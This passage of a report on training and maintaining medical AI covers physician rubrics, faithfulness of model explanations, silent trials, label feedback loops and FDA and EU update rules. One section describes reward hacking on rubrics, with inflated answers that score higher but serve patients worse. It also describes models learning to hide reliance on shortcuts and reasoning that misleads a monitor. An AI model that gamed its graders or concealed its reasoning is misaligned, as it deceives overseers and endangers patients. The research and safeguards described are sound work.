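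| Training | HealthBench | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 65.2 |
| Example answers | 35.1 | 59.5 |
| Rubric with points added up | 31.9 | 62.6 |
| Rubric with criteria grouped | 34.7 | 65.1 |

Example answers produced the largest gain on HealthBench but lowered the exam score by almost six points. The examples came from a public rubric collection, so the result doesn't show what effect physicians' own corrections would have.

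Rubrics that need less work from physicians also seem to help. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), three language models proposed criteria and a fourth kept only those that all three supported. The resulting system ranked first among the open models tested on six of nine benchmarks. Two medical experts, who did not know which method produced each rubric, rated the *ConRub-Med* rubrics as more clinically relevant than rubrics from a single model. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that reusable criteria worked about as well in training as criteria that people wrote for each question.

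Commercial developers also use feedback from physicians. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* states that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and caution. The physicians judged the text, so their reviews, like the benchmark gains above, don't show whether the reasons reflect what determined the answers.

### Whether grading changes the model or only the text

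The main objection to training on written reasons is that the grader sees only the text. If the model loses points for reporting that it used a shortcut but not for omitting this, training can teach it to stop mentioning the shortcut. Its reasons would then score higher while its answers still depended on the shortcut.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested this outside medicine. In one task, a language model had to choose "his" or "her" for a sentence about a person with a named occupation, and the prompt told it not to rely on stereotypes. The researchers then replaced the occupation with a neutral word such as "person" and asked again. If the model gave the stereotypical answer only when the occupation was present, and its explanation didn't mention the occupation's influence, they counted the explanation as unfaithful.

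Before training, 13.7% of explanations were unfaithful. Training on pairs ranked by one reward model raised this to 20.8%, but with a different reward model it was 13.2%. The harm therefore depends on which explanations the reward model ranks higher.

Rubric training has a related problem. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training a model on the sum of its rubric points raised its rubric score by about five points, but its score on physician-written criteria held out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model produced more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

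The model could make up for missing the most important decision by collecting points for easy extra advice. Grouping the criteria limits this, because a group counts only if the response meets all its criteria. In the invented case, suppose the first, second and fourth criteria form a group worth 12 points, the sum of their sizes, and the advice is worth 2. The original response fails the group because it uses the scan order, so it earns 2 ÷ 14 = 0.14 instead of 0.6. Grouping, along with a condition that cancels each group's credit if there is a serious failure, raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

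Better graders don't fully solve the problem. In the medical test of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of strong language models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that graders sometimes give high marks for information missing from the response. Language models did the grading in these comparisons, so physicians might have judged the responses differently.

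These rubric results measure the quality of answers, which is easier to measure than faithfulness. Zafar and colleagues' image tests address the objection more directly. Training that rewarded correct answers to image questions raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%, but the share of answers that changed when the researchers swapped the image fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) found no statistically significant gain in accuracy from this type of training. The paper's own method, which trains on deliberately difficult mismatched examples, raised accuracy by 6.7 points, but the paper describes it as an incomplete fix.

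Training a model on feedback about its written reasons can also remove a useful warning. Before the correction, the physician could at least see the scan order mentioned in step 2. If that step is missing afterwards, the model may have stopped using the scan order, or it may only have stopped mentioning it. Ferreira and colleagues cite work in which developers monitored a model's reasoning during training and used the monitor to train it, and the model learned to write reasoning that misled the monitor.

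Despite this objection, physicians' grades can still help improve accuracy, clarity and advice. When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, changing the reasoning can also change the answer. But grades cannot show that the reasoning is faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends measuring faithfulness alongside the grading, in a separate study that edits the input.

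Developers could take 200 notes that mention a scan order, remove the order from a copy of each, and run the model on both versions before and after training. Suppose that before training, removing the order changes the diagnosis in 60 cases, and the original reasons mention the order in 50 of them. After training, removing it still changes the diagnosis in 55 cases, but the reasons mention it in only 5. A physician would give the new reasons higher grades, although the model relies on the order almost as much as before and its reasons now mention it far less often.

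Developers can also give the result of such a test to the reward model that grades responses. Ferreira and colleagues did this by adding a statement to a response whenever removing the occupation changed the answer, so that the reward model could penalise explanations that hid the occupation's influence. This reduced unfaithful explanations to 10.7% in the setting where ordinary training had raised them to 20.8%. It showed little consistent improvement on a second task, in which the prompt contained the solution to a maths problem and told the model not to use it. Developers also need to know which feature to remove, so someone would still have to suspect that scan order matters before testing it.

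## Running the feedback loop in a deployed system

A model that passes every test before release can still become unsafe in use. Hospitals buy new scanners, change how they treat patients and admit different people, and any of these changes can create a shortcut or make an old one more harmful. Developers can retrain the model on recent data, but Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) warn that updates can introduce new risks. For example, the model may already have influenced the diagnoses in the new training data.

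### When to check

Before release, developers can run the tests described earlier on stored images. They should catch a well-known shortcut such as the chest drain at this stage, when no patient depends on the result. But these tests can't show how the model will handle images from a scanner the hospital buys next year.

The next check is a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients and software records its predictions without showing them to the treating clinicians. The model receives X-rays as they arrive, including those taken before anyone has inserted a drain. Because the model doesn't influence the clinicians' diagnoses, those diagnoses can be used to test it. Auditors can also review the explanations without affecting anyone's care.

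Silent trials can take a long time to collect the cases that matter most. A hospital that sees two collapsed lungs without a drain each week would need about six months to collect 50. If the model detected 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would still run from about 67% to 89%.

A silent trial also can't show how clinicians will react to the model. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, point out that a silent trial therefore can't detect errors that spread from predictions into later training labels. Teams have to look for these errors once the model is in use.

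### Triggers for a review

Some events should prompt an immediate review of a deployed model.

| Trigger | What to examine | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner, software update or care protocol | Accuracy and explanations in the first cases after the change | Changes that nobody reports to the team |
| Lower accuracy in one subgroup | Features that the misclassified cases share | Faults in small or unrecorded groups, and errors that have entered the labels |
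| Cluster of overridden predictions | Features that the overridden cases share | Errors that clinicians accept |
| Shift in what explanations highlight | Images from before and after the shift | Shortcuts present since release, and features that the explanations can't show |

A change in software can do as much harm as a change in patients. Nestor and colleagues found that model performance dropped steeply in 2008, when a Boston hospital replaced its record system. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used records from the same hospital and avoided the drop by matching the old and new codes for each measurement. Retraining is therefore not always the right fix, and sometimes a model has to be taken out of use. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, cite a sepsis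 model that went out of service after COVID-19 changed the data it received.

To use overrides as a trigger, the hospital has to record them. Pan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, recommends logging each override with what later happened to the patient. The outcome is necessary because the clinician may have been wrong to override the model.

Suppose clinicians normally override 4% of predictions but override 12 of 100 from one X-ray machine. Chance alone would produce 12 or more overrides in fewer than one in a thousand such samples. A team that checks 50 machines and wards every month makes 600 comparisons a year, so an alert threshold of 12 overrides per 100 predictions would still produce a false alert every two or three years, which seems reasonable for an early warning.

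Explanations can give an even earlier warning because the team doesn't have to wait for a confirmed diagnosis. A deployed model normally stays the same between updates, so if its heatmaps shift, the images must have changed. For example, one corner's share of the heatmap score might rise from 3% to 12% after a ward starts using machines that print text there. The team would still have to test whether the text affects predictions. But if the model has relied on chest drains since its release, its heatmaps may never shift. Auditors should therefore also review a random sample of cases at regular intervals.

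### How a model corrupts its own training labels

Suppose 100 patients have a collapsed lung, and 80 of them have a drain. The model relies on the drain, so it detects those 80 and misses the other 20. Clinicians notice 5 of the misses but accept the model's result for the other 15, so the hospital's records list only 85 patients as having a collapsed lung.

| | True figures | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
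| Collapsed lungs | 100 | 85 |
| Collapsed lungs without a drain | 20 | 5 |
| Share of collapsed lungs with a drain | 80% | 94% |
| Share of collapsed lungs the model detects | 80% | 94% |

If developers retrain the model on these records, they will teach it that 15 of the 20 undrained collapses are healthy lungs. The new model will probably rely on the drain even more. If they test the old model on these records, it will appear to detect 94% of collapsed lungs, although it has not improved.

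The usual triggers would reveal little of this, because clinicians overrode only 5 of the 20 errors and accuracy among patients without a drain looks higher in the records than it is. Some of the other 15 patients will return with worse symptoms and be diagnosed correctly, but the training data will stay wrong unless someone also corrects the label on the first X-ray.

False alarms can also affect the labels. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may offer comfort care instead of treatment, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction. Correct predictions can make the records misleading too. When a warning leads to treatment that saves the patient, the records show dangerous symptoms followed by survival, much like those of the asthma patients in the pneumonia data.

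*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens when a new risk score replaces one that already guides treatment. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of a bad outcome without extra care. The old score flags them, doctors intervene, and only 20% have the bad outcome. A new score trained on those records gives the group a risk of 20%. If doctors then stop intervening, the true risk returns to 40%.

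### Simulations of repeated retraining

In 2020 Adam and colleagues simulated the effect of false alarms using records of 31,269 intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. They updated models year by year and, in the worst case, recorded a death every time a model falsely predicted one. Without these false records, a regularly updated model did much better than one trained only on the first two years, but with them it did worse.

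The damage did not always show up in the AUROC. In one test, a logistic regression model began with a false-alarm rate of 20%, wrongly predicting death for one in five survivors. The researchers reset the cut-off after each update to keep the rate at 20%, but the corrupted records counted some false alarms as correct, so the true rate on clean test cases kept rising. The AUROC stayed about the same because the model still ranked patients in much the same order.

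The choice of training data made a large difference. Retraining on only the previous year's records was among the worst options, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting quickly to change. Retraining on all the records, including those from before deployment, slowed the rise in false alarms. False alarms also rose more slowly when the simulated clinicians didn't always follow the model.

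The 2022 study by Adam and colleagues again examined the worst case, in which every false alarm became a wrong label. With an initial false-alarm rate of 20%, neural networks with more layers deteriorated faster than simpler models because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Standard methods for preventing memorisation reduced this deterioration considerably. In a test on income data, more frequent updates did no extra harm if developers kept the original training set, but did cause extra harm if they discarded older cases.

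The study also compared two ways of halving the number of false alarms that became labels. Either humans corrected a random half of them, or developers changed the model's cut-off so that it made half as many. The model deteriorated less with the random corrections, probably because changing the cut-off removes only borderline errors and leaves the most confident ones in the training data. This supports keeping clinicians' judgments independent of the model, even if clinicians catch only some of its mistakes.

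In one simulation, Vaid and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care. They assumed that acting on the model's correct warnings prevented 5% of the deaths it had predicted. After one round of retraining, the AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when the model had no effect on care. Specificity, the share of survivors the model correctly identified, was 0.27 instead of 0.44.

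These losses seem too large for such a small effect on patients, and another assumption may explain part of them. The researchers also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model correctly predicted would survive, to represent neglect of patients rated as low-risk. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would die, a model that detects 90% of deaths with a specificity of 0.44 would prevent four or five deaths through successful warnings, while neglect would add about four. The added deaths occur among patients with low scores, so developers must lower the cut-off to keep detecting 90% of deaths, which produces many more false alarms. The result therefore doesn't show that a model's success alone would cause losses this large.

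In another experiment, using a model that predicted kidney injury corrupted the labels for training a later model that predicted death, because preventing the injury also prevented some deaths. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When the first model's warnings prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the records, and the later model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

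Evidence from a working system suggests smaller losses. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to choose realistic settings for a simulation. The setting closest to actual use assumed that about 10% of correct alerts prevented the outcome. The AUROC changed by less than 2% at each retraining, but the losses accumulated.

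The Toronto results are a better guide to a typical ward than the worst-case simulations, but they come from one hospital and one type of prediction. The study examined outcomes, not feedback on explanations. An X-ray model that relies on a shortcut could do more damage, because clinicians might accept the same kind of error repeatedly.

### Keeping reliable labels

The best protection is a set of diagnoses that the model could not have influenced. For a suspected collapsed lung, these could come from a later CT scan or from radiologists who read the X-ray without seeing the model's output. As in an audit, clinicians also need to give their opinion before they see the prediction. Adam and colleagues (2022) recommend recording it both before and immediately after the prediction appears. They suggest doing this for a random fraction of patients, since doing it for everyone would disrupt care.

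Random checks can reveal that some labels are wrong, but they will find only a few of the errors. Suppose the 100 patients above are part of a group of 1,000, and the model also raises 30 false alarms that clinicians correctly reject. The model and the clinicians agree that 885 patients have no collapse, and they are wrong about 15 of them. If radiologists reread 200 of these 885 X-rays at random, they will find about three of the errors. If none of those three patients has a drain, the team should then reread as many of the other X-rays without drains as it can.

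Software cannot reliably replace this rereading. Adam and colleagues tested three automatic methods for finding wrong labels and found that labels corrupted by the model's own errors were harder to detect than random mistakes. On one dataset, none of the methods did better than chance.

A simpler approach is to discard the cases that the model may have affected. In the simulations of false alarms, dropping every patient with a predicted death worked better than the more sophisticated methods. Colacci and colleagues suggest removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome, but this would also remove genuine false alarms that the model could learn from. Neither rule removes accepted misses. To do that, developers would have to drop everyone the model classified as healthy, which in the example is 890 of the 1,000 patients.

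A team should also keep a fixed test set with independent labels and never train on it. Every version of the model is then tested on the same cases, so corrupted labels can't make a new version look better. The set will become outdated as equipment and patients change, so the team can add a second set of recent cases, also with independent labels, and report the two results separately.

Comparing hospital records from before and after deployment can give another warning. In 2020 Adam and colleagues proposed testing whether the share of recorded cases that the model detects has risen significantly. In the example above, this share rises from 80 of 100 to 80 of 85, which is statistically significant. A real improvement in detection would produce the same rise, but if nobody has changed the model, the labels are the more likely cause.

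Clinicians' feedback on explanations needs similar protection, because a clinician who sees heatmaps highlight the same feature for a year may come to accept it as valid evidence. Some auditors should therefore come from outside the departments that use the model. The record for each label and each judgment of an explanation should include whether the clinician had already seen the model's output.

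Version records let the team trace and reverse a bad update. They should include the model, training data, labels, image-processing settings, clinicians' feedback and test results. The team should keep the previous version ready to run and decide in advance what result would make them return to it. However, the previous version still has the old shortcut and may not work with a new scanner. In that case, the safe course is to switch the model off and return to ordinary care.

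### What regulators allow and require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI systems as medical devices. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get specified updates approved in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. FDA reviews the plan with the application for the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes without a new application for each one.

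The guidance consists of recommendations and isn't legally binding in itself. In a December 2024 edition, FDA asks for details of data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. It also asks for a "detailed description of the specific, planned device modifications", so a promise to remove whatever artifacts clinicians find would probably be too vague. A plan to retrain on images from new scanners, with set tests and limits, seems more suitable. The guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

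The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 15 requires manufacturers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops.

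Under Article 43, a system that continues to learn doesn't need a new assessment for changes the manufacturer specified at the first one. This resembles the American plan. It is less clear whether "continues to learn" includes a model that stays fixed between occasional updates. The labels can become corrupted in either case, so a manufacturer would be wise to guard against feedback loops.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, a year later than before. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, have until 2 December 2027. While the amendment was still provisional,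 a commentary on Mondaq noted that medical devices had not received the exemption given to machinery and would probably have to comply with both the AI Act and existing device law.

### An example of a flagged artifact

Suppose a hospital uses a commercial model to detect collapsed lungs. Two radiologists report that its heatmaps highlight text printed by new portable X-ray machines, and the hospital wants to retrain the model. A safe response would run as follows:

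1. The hospital warns users and stops using the model on images from those machines until it knows whether the text affects predictions.
2. The manufacturer tests this by inserting and removing the text, with control edits for comparison.
3. If the model relies on the text, the hospital collects images from the new machines with and without a collapse. Radiologists label them without seeing the model's output.
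4. The manufacturer retrains the model on the original data and the new images, then tests it on the fixed test set and on separate images from the new machines.
5. The corrected version runs silently beside the old one on the hospital's current patients.
6. The manufacturer releases the corrected version under a new number, and the hospital keeps the means to withdraw it.

The hospital shouldn't retrain the model on its own and assume that the manufacturer's approval still applies. In the United States, the manufacturer has to check whether its authorised plan covers the change. If the plan includes retraining for new X-ray machines and the update passes the specified tests, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If the plan covers only a different type of change, such as adjusting the cut-off, the manufacturer has to determine whether the correction needs a new application.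 Using software to remove the text before the image reaches the model also changes the device, so it requires the same check.

In the European Union, existing device law governs the update until August 2028. After that, the manufacturer will also have to show that the update fits the changes it specified at the first assessment, or find out whether the update needs a new assessment. The radiologists' ability to reject the model's output and stop using the model on the new machines is part of the human oversight that Article 14 requires. If the manufacturer used the hospital's ordinary diagnoses instead of the independent labels in step 3, some of the model's errors could end up in its training data, which is the problem Article 15 addresses.
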